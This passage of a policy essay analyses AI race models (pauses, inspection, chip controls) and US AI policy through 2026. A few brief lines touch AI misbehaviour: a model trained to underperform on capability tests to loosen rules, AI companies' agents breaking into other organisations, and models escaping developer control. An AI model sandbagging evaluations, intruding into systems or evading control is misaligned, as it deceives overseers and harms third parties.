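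One country's rules probably couldn't slow its own companies if there were a foreign competitor, and the model doesn't include one. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan adds a foreign competitor and finds that it would overtake companies held to 0.06% after about 13.6 months. For a country acting alone, the 47% from a one-year delay is therefore a better guide than the 6%.

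### Fewer competitors

A government could also reduce competitive pressure by reducing the number of companies. In Gan's model, when two companies race, they spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. That probability is 75% with three companies and 81% with four. Going from three companies to two would reduce the danger almost as much as a common rule with a one-year limit.

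These figures assume that each company's computing power stays the same however many companies there are. A real merger would combine two companies' computing power, so the result might be different. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that companies divide a fixed pool of resources. They also find that more companies make the race more dangerous, because each company then spends more of its resources on speed and less on safety.

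In their model, building AGI is worth the risk to the company that does it as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that they race because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that such a company could sincerely want regulation, since a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

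The same critical number of companies determines whether restricting computing power helps. When there are few companies, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but when there are many, it makes the race more dangerous. A government that limited every company's chips without considering how many were competing could therefore increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita et al. also see some promise in a public AI project, as long as it puts safety before speed, the reverse of the crash programme Aschenbrenner wanted.

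They are more hopeful than Gan about unilateral restraint. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down after a small act of restraint only if the prize is large enough compared with the ordinary business, and with his numbers rivals don't react at all. Neither result comes from data about real companies, so it's hard to say which is closer to the truth.

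Competition doesn't always make companies hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that it can lead to a race to the bottom, but also that a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. Merging companies to reduce competition would still concentrate power.

### What a government would have to know and enforce

Gan assumes that companies obey the common rule, but they would have a strong reason to cheat. By his formula, a company that secretly raised its research share from 0.06% to 0.25% of its computing power would finish a year before its rivals and have a 55% chance of winning the prize. It's hard to imagine an auditor reliably noticing such a small change.

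The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would be easier to check. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities about as much as another 5% for capability research would. In Gan's model, a common rule gives a 40% probability of catastrophe at a 5% research share and 52% at 10%, which is roughly the share if the safety work's effect on capabilities is counted. The extra safety research would lower both figures somewhat, but an enforceable rule would probably still leave the probability much higher than the 6% figure.

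Even this rule would need auditors inside the companies, with about as much access as employees have. It would also need to close loopholes. For example, a company could sell its model to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back, all of which would count as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

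Telling safety research from capability research is even harder, because most projects involve some of both. The group proposes requiring companies to publish nearly everything they do with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used that computing power for capability research would then pay for all of the research but share the benefits with its competitors.

Gan considers the extreme case of the same idea, in which every company publishes all its capability findings at once. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace of the common rule without any speed limit. In practice, though, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

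The government would also have to measure how capable the models are, including unreleased models that companies use internally. Companies might train a model to do badly on the tests to keep the rules loose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing how much it improves.

A fixed research share also slows companies down at the wrong time. Most of the extra months come early, when models are still fairly weak, but most of the danger comes at the end. A year of delay used later could well do more good than the 47% in Gan's model implies. Another of the group's proposals slows the later stages more by allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

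The group would most like a limit on the danger itself. Independent assessors would estimate the risk at each company, and the government could require it to stay below, say, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods and to slow down when it matters most.

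But such a limit relies on the assessors' judgment, so officials could use it to punish a company they disliked, and this would be hard to prove. A fixed share of computing power is the same for every company, which makes favouritism easier to spot. The best rule for a competent and accountable government could therefore be a bad one for a government that companies and voters have reason to distrust. That government would do better with the cruder fixed share, even though it would gain less safety for each month of delay.

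## Whether a foreign rival cancels out one government's restraint

Even the best domestic rule doesn't bind companies in another country. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies caught up, as Trump fears, the Chinese companies might build the dangerous AI themselves, which would leave the world no safer. China might also end up more powerful. How likely this is depends largely on how far ahead the leading country is when it slows down.

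### How long a lead lasts

A country that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety research. It can stop making its models more capable while it does this research, then resume before its rival catches up. A six-month lead probably allows a pause of more than six months, because a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 60 units ahead and both countries advance by 10 units a month, so the lead is six months. The follower gets 2 of its 10 units from its own research. The other 8 come from learning what the leader already knows, and they shrink in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops, the follower closes the first 30 units in less than four months. By then it gains only 4 units a month from learning, and the remaining 30 units take more than eight months. The leader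 therefore has about 12 months before the follower catches up. It would have only six if the follower got all 10 units from its own research.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the companion to his model of racing companies, Gan assumes that the follower starts roughly six months behind, closes 10.6% of the gap each month by learning, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Learning supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which judged the lead to be between four and eight months, and calculated the 81% from them. He didn't measure any of these figures himself.

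Correct estimates of the American lead over China can differ because they measure different things. They might measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped, or how much computing power each country has. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up, but its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

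Comparing models on public tests measures only the lag, and it leaves out models that companies have built but not released. It can also make a follower look more self-sufficient than it is, if the follower got its results by learning from the leader's models. A government considering a pause most needs to know the catch-up time, but nobody can observe that until a leader stops.

### What a pause by one country could achieve

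If both countries race at full speed in Gan's main scenario, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. The leader's AI accounts for 67 of those percentage points and the follower's for 13. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its capability research budget into safety research, the probability falls to 29%. The leader restarts just as the follower catches up, but the leader's computing power has quadrupled by then, so it soon pulls ahead again. If the leader instead spends the year serving customers and gives no computing power to safety research, the probability falls only to 71%.

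The results depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes its takeoff:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global catastrophe probability if the first to finish ends the danger from the other | Global catastrophe probability if both continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
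| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 2.5% on capability and 5% on safety | 57% | 83% |
| Limits the danger per month | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The middle column suggests that a foreign rival cancels much of a country's restraint but not all of it. In Gan's model without a rival, the best fixed share for capability research is 0.06%, which lowers the probability from 75% to 6%. With a rival, companies need a share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until they finish. The best share is then 2.5%, which lowers the probability from 80% to 57%, a third of the percentage-point reduction without a rival.

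When there is a foreign rival, limiting the danger and requiring older models are both worse than racing. Without a rival, these rules would lower the probability from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. They slow companies down mostly in the dangerous last stage, which makes sense in a country on its own. But with a rival, the follower catches up at that stage, and two countries then run very dangerous models for longer. A government that ignored its rival could choose a rule that made everyone less safe.

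The middle column is also based on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps through what Gan calls a defensive intervention, but he doesn't explain how. Ending the danger from China or the United States would be difficult because both have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge economic and military advantage from AI wouldn't let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

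If the winner can't stop the other country, a 12-month pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still finishes its own takeoff with less safety knowledge. The pause helps much more if the follower also becomes more careful. With the pause, the probability is 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and 47% if it instead keeps its usual safety programme and adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Sharing safety research this way without pausing leaves the probability at 94%. A leader that pauses therefore has good reason to share its safety research while guarding the research that makes models more capable.

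All these figures depend on how quickly AI improves and on the same guesses about safety research as Gan's domestic model. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, the best unilateral pause would leave the probability at 49%, compared with 87% for racing, even if the first country to finish could end the danger from the other.

### What a country loses by falling behind

A country might accept being overtaken for a few months but not forever. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent.

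Sytsma models two economies and tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. These gaps widen because using AI produces lessons that improve it, better AI gets more use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation narrows them, and at one plausible speed it halves a technological gap in five years.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen values for these forces. In about a fifth of them, any early lead faded. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. Lengthening the initial advantage from three months to 24 barely changed how often a lead faded, but when investment adjusted quickly, it raised the share of simulations with the 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

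The most important factor was whether better AI directly helped the leader improve its AI further, as it did in 96% of the simulations that reached the 100-fold gap. These shares aren't forecasts, because Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range in which more than 60% of the values make a technological gap self-reinforcing. A high share of extreme outcomes was therefore likely from the start.

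The model therefore supports the fear of falling behind mainly for AI that improves itself. It also assumes that the AI stays under control, which is least plausible for such AI. If imitation is stronger, a country that pauses for a year would probably lose some income and then recover.

A country that fell behind couldn't count on recovering later. Sytsma also simulates a follower that tries to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength effort prevents the 100-fold gap within 20 years in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it.

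### When a rival would stop too

In Gan's simulations of a unilateral pause, the follower races regardless of what the leader does, though a real government might not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two selfish states would each choose to stop developing superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence development.

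In the game, a front-runner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes complete precautions. This makes it less likely to win, but it can still win, so the game's "moratorium" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. When W is 1, a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely. If both states are also fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5.

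Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause in these cases:

- If its rival has paused, when C is at least 5.18q − 1.
- If its rival is racing, when C is at least 19.73q − 1.

(In general, with s = 0.85 and B = (1 − s) ÷ σ, the multipliers of q are W(1 − e^(−B)) ÷ (1 − s) and sW(e^B − 1) ÷ (1 − s).)

The table applies these formulas to a small gap, where the front-runner would win 55% of the time if both made the same choice, and a large one, where it would win 88% of the time:

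| Lowest C at which a state pauses | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner, if the laggard has paused | 1.3 | 0 |
| Front-runner, if the laggard is racing | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the front-runner has paused | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, if the front-runner is racing | 9.9 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds", and each gap leads to three of them as C rises. With a small gap:

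- Below 1.8, both states race. This is the world of Preemption.
- Between 1.8 and 7.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races. This is Trust.
- Above 7.9, both pause. This is Safe Harmony.

With a large gap, both race if C is below 1.4 and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion. The laggard has little to lose by racing, since it would win only 12% of the time if both paused, and racing against a paused front-runner raises that to 38%.

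With the large gap, restraint can also be worthwhile even if the rival never joins in. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only the front-runner pauses, it falls to about 6%, and the front-runner still wins 62% of the time. With the small gap, pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 12% and cuts the front-runner's chance of winning from 55% to 21%. A rival therefore cancels most of the benefit of restraint when the two states are close, and less than half when the leader is far ahead.

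These thresholds aren't very demanding. A government that took a 15% chance of extinction seriously would surely consider extinction more than 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. But many officials don't believe the chance is anywhere near 15%. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, the international declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. That is fairly weak evidence, since a government can sign a declaration without giving up anything.

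The size of the prize, W, also matters. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold in the large-gap case from 3.6 to 2.2. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, governments may be overestimating the prize. In the world of Trust, as for the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game, a government can make a large difference just by convincing its rival that it will pause.

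### Why growing compute makes an agreement harder to keep

A mutual pause, like the one in Plan A, avoids the problem of a rival catching up, but at first it isn't much safer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 12-month mutual pause gives a catastrophe probability of 27%, against 29% for the unilateral pause of the same length. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. The probability is 7% after a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3% after 36 months. (These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it can't, the probability after 24 months is 79%.)

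Each country would be tempted to cheat, however. Gan gives each country these payoffs, which he chose for illustration:

- Both pause: 2.5 each.
- Both race: 1 each.
- One country secretly races and the other finds out too late: 3.2 for the cheat and 0.6 for the other.

If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing too, and both get 1. Cheating brings no expected gain if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This is a surprisingly low requirement, but it only removes the average gain from cheating, and at 32% about two thirds of attempts would still succeed.

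The longer the pause lasts, the faster inspectors must work to have the same chance of catching a cheat, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. One that waits a year has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7.

Inspection costs money, and each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 minus 1). Enough inspection costs each country 0.86 at the start, but the cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months and 1.8 after two years. From 18.9 months on, neither country would voluntarily keep paying. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts for almost 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5, because it makes keeping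 the agreement more valuable.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need either much cheaper inspection or a limit on new chips. The plan's joint control of the chip supply could provide that limit.

The burden of inspection could be greater than Gan allows, because he counts only money and other resources. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical. Inspectors would therefore need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies, rather than a traditional arms-control treaty, to make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware.

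On the other hand, Gan may exaggerate how tempting cheating is. He assumes that passing the leader's frozen models is valuable in itself. But in his simulation, the leader still finishes its takeoff first even if it waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the first day. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The danger is greater when the two countries have equal computing power. The follower would then need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, and the countries could not reach an agreement at Gan's original inspection cost.

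### Chip controls as a way of changing the lead

A government can also try to lengthen its lead, and the United States has used chip export controls for this since 2022. Gan simulates restrictions that slow the follower's own research by a quarter. The follower then needs 13.5 months instead of 12 to catch a paused leader. If better security at AI companies halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the follower needs 14.9 months.

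The extra time reduces risk mainly if the leader uses it to pause for longer. If the pause stays at 12 months, the hardware restrictions lower the probability of catastrophe only from 29% to 28%. If the leader extends its pause as far as it can without losing its lead, the probability falls to 24%. Better security lowers the probability to 25% with a 12-month pause and to 18% with an extended one. A government that restricts chips to get further ahead, and then lets its companies race, gives up most of this benefit.

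Chip controls can also help or hinder an agreement. In Gan's model, they help an agreement last, because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up in secret. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a laggard that is further behind is harder to persuade. Its threshold for joining a pause was 3.6 when the gap was large and 1.8 when it was small. The enforced tie in Plan A is one way to avoid this problem.

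In 2026, the American government has restricted China's access to the best chips but allowed some sales under licence, including of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 16 November, it tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

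In the same week, Trump suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He had reportedly put off tougher limits, and said he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict certain Nvidia chips. So the size of the American lead may depend on which officials prevail within one administration, as well as on who wins an election.

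It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed China. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that stopping further controls was very important for China. This suggests that Chinese leaders expect the controls to hurt, but it doesn't show how many months of lead the controls have added. Chinese companies could reduce the effect by using the chips Nvidia redesigned after the 2022 rule, H200s sold under licence, and foreign data centres.

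The controls also expose the United States to retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China has suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of November. Chinese officials could also bring back controls on rare earths.

### What China and the United States have agreed

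China does not clearly behave like a follower that always races. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". But the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's leading companies, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion in investment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can.

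In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

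Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that it needed watching. The two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

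The measures the American and Chinese governments have announced don't limit how fast either country develops AI or allow inspections, so neither has given up any competitive advantage. A channel for reporting incidents could still keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sharing methods for testing models could matter more, because if neither country can stop the other from developing transformative AI, the danger depends heavily on how much care the trailing country takes. American testing methods might make Chinese developers more careful even while the two governments compete.

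## What changed in AI when governments changed course, 2023 to 2026

The American government changed its approach to AI several times between 2023 and 2026 while companies kept competing. We can therefore test whether government matters, or whether competition settles nearly everything, by checking how much companies' behaviour changed when the policy did.

This is only a rough test, because the technology was changing too. A company that took more care in 2026 than in 2023 may have done so because its model was more dangerous. We need to know what companies would have done without each government decision. Nobody can observe that, but there are sometimes good clues, such as what a company had announced beforehand.

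### Biden's order, its repeal and the action plan

President Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. It called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. But according to the Center for American Progress, the order contained only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small. The better-known rule required companies to report safety test results but gave officials no power to stop a release.

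Companies would probably have done most of this testing anyway. In July 2023, before the order, seven of them (including OpenAI and Anthropic) had promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. The order made part of this promise mandatory, which matters mainly for companies that would have broken it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers could then have stopped showing their models to the government, but at least Anthropic did not. Anthropic says that in the weeks before it launched Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards. So the repeal made little visible difference to one of the most cautious companies. Its effect on less cautious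 companies is harder to know, because once they no longer had to report, they could test less without telling anyone.

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed his own order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) describes it as a step towards an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". CIO Dive reported that the plan came out that July with more than 90 policy actions. Law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists faster permits for data centres, chip factories and energy projects, and help for companies selling complete packages of American chips and models to allies.

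Companies already wanted to build data centres and sell abroad, so the plan mostly helped them do that. Faster permits may have brought some construction forward. Trump often claimed that his actions had brought in trillions of dollars of investment, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). But companies were competing for the same customers before he took office, and it's hard to see why they would have stopped investing under another president.

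### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Anthropic had been negotiating a contract to provide AI on classified systems and wanted to rule out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Months later, the administration was still defending the designation in federal court.

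Officials who disliked Anthropic's terms could have bought from another company without making the designation, and another president might well have done that. The decision changed which company supplied the Pentagon. It may not have changed what the armed forces could do with AI, since they had a replacement within a day and OpenAI said its contract ruled out similar uses.

The designation didn't stop Anthropic's rapid growth either. The larger effect may have been on other companies. They had seen what could happen to a developer that argued with the government, and they would soon have to decide how to respond to the government's requests about new models.

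### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix their systems first. The US administration, which had spent a year removing rules, then began designing a review of new models. Some officials publicly compared the review to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. However, Tech Policy Press notes that both the draft and final orders explicitly forbade mandatory licensing.

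The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The cut came after Trump called off the signing on 21 May. He reportedly did so following calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Mythos more or less forced the government to act, but the president could still choose how much to ask for, and people close to the industry seem to have influenced that choice.

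The text that Trump signed on 2 June is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. These are its main requirements:

- Within 60 days, agencies must create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- By the same deadline, agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.
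- Within 30 days, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
- The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

All these duties fall on officials, so a developer that ignores the framework doesn't break the order. The 30 days are a maximum and come before the release to trusted partners. Just Security criticises press reports that described them as a review before release to the public. The order sets the threshold by hacking ability alone, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its developers' control, wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

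The framework alone probably wouldn't have changed much. Anthropic was already letting officials test its models, and OpenAI wanted the government to go further. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations because no lab should make such decisions alone. Ten days later, an action by the Commerce Department made the framework hard to refuse.

### Who suspended Fable 5, and on what authority

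Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter ordering the suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis of the letter by the law firm Mayer Brown. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he distinguished such letters from export licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review.

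It's less clear who prompted the letter. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get round the model's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, and named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments.

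Only Lutnick's responsibility for the suspension can be documented. None of this shows that Trump personally ordered it. A president chooses the commerce secretary, but a different secretary under the same president might have phoned Anthropic instead.

The government didn't publish the letter. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
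- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia.

Both were a stretch. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. The rule about military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

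The department usually sends letters of this kind about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department had never used one so broadly. A year earlier, it had announced that it would rescind Biden's AI export rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June covered selected organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment"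 with American interests.

These commitments may not have made Fable much safer, because Anthropic was already doing at least part of what it promised Lutnick. In its statement of 12 June, before it had negotiated anything, the company described monitoring the model to catch attacks quickly and keeping customer data for 30 days to help with this.

The effect on OpenAI is easier to see. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that GPT-5.6 was launching to a limited group "at the request of the US government" instead of the open launch the company had planned. The administration had approved a broad release by 8 July, so the government delayed the wide release of a leading model by about 12 days without issuing an order. This is the best evidence of a government effect in the period, because Altman said what OpenAI would otherwise have done.

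When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler himself made the connection to the June order. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

However, delays of 12 and 18 days are far shorter than the one-year slowdown in Gan's model of racing companies. They also affected releases rather than research. Anthropic could still train its next model in June, although Lutnick's letter kept its foreign employees away from Mythos 5 for two weeks. A short delay before release can help against hacking by giving defenders time to repair their software, but it does very little to stop a company losing control of a model inside its own data centre.

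### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations, which made loss of control harder to ignore. On 29 September the White House presented another executive order and an accord that leading companies had signed. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

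Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month to admit independent evaluators, and the accord largely repeated that promise. Signatories that had made no such promise would have to change more. By November OpenAI had introduced evaluators whom the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded". According to iDNES.cz, the companies met government officials in early December and promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord will remain mainly a statement of intent until the auditors start work and report something a company would have preferred to keep private.

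The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October. He tasked it with coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

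The Justice Department then created its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Neither body's stated task includes limiting what companies train. The Force might still improve the government's capacity, since several departments had been dealing with AI companies separately and Lutnick had acted without consulting the others. So far, the Force's clearest effect on companies is that they have given dates for promises they made in September.

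### The midterm elections and December 2026

The Democrats' victory on 3 November gave Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Voters also passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres. Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity (cited in Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

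That figure is a forecast, and the count of ballot measures makes the backlash look broader than it was. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only require approval or change zoning rules. Cato opposes a national ban on data centres, but that doesn't affect these counts.

Investors didn't expect the election to slow companies down much. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* reports that analysts still expected robust capital spending on AI in 2027 (Revell, 2026). The National quotes a strategist at Saxo Bank who expected two years of confrontation and gridlock rather than a quick reversal of policy. These forecasts only weakly support the view that competition matters more than politics, because Trump was still president and could veto bills. Investors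 weren't predicting what companies would do under a government determined to restrain them.

The companies also kept releasing models. Within weeks of the vote, Anthropic released a new Claude Fable, OpenAI a new GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google two new models. They must have started work on these long before the vote, so we can't conclude that they ignored the result.

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and people disagree about what it will do. Hashim expects a law within a few months that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it because he hates losing and may blame his advisers for the defeat. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, citing the veto, the filibuster and disagreement among Democrats about licensing and liability. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee in charge,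 wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. If passed, these would be the first common federal rules on the safety of advanced models. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027".

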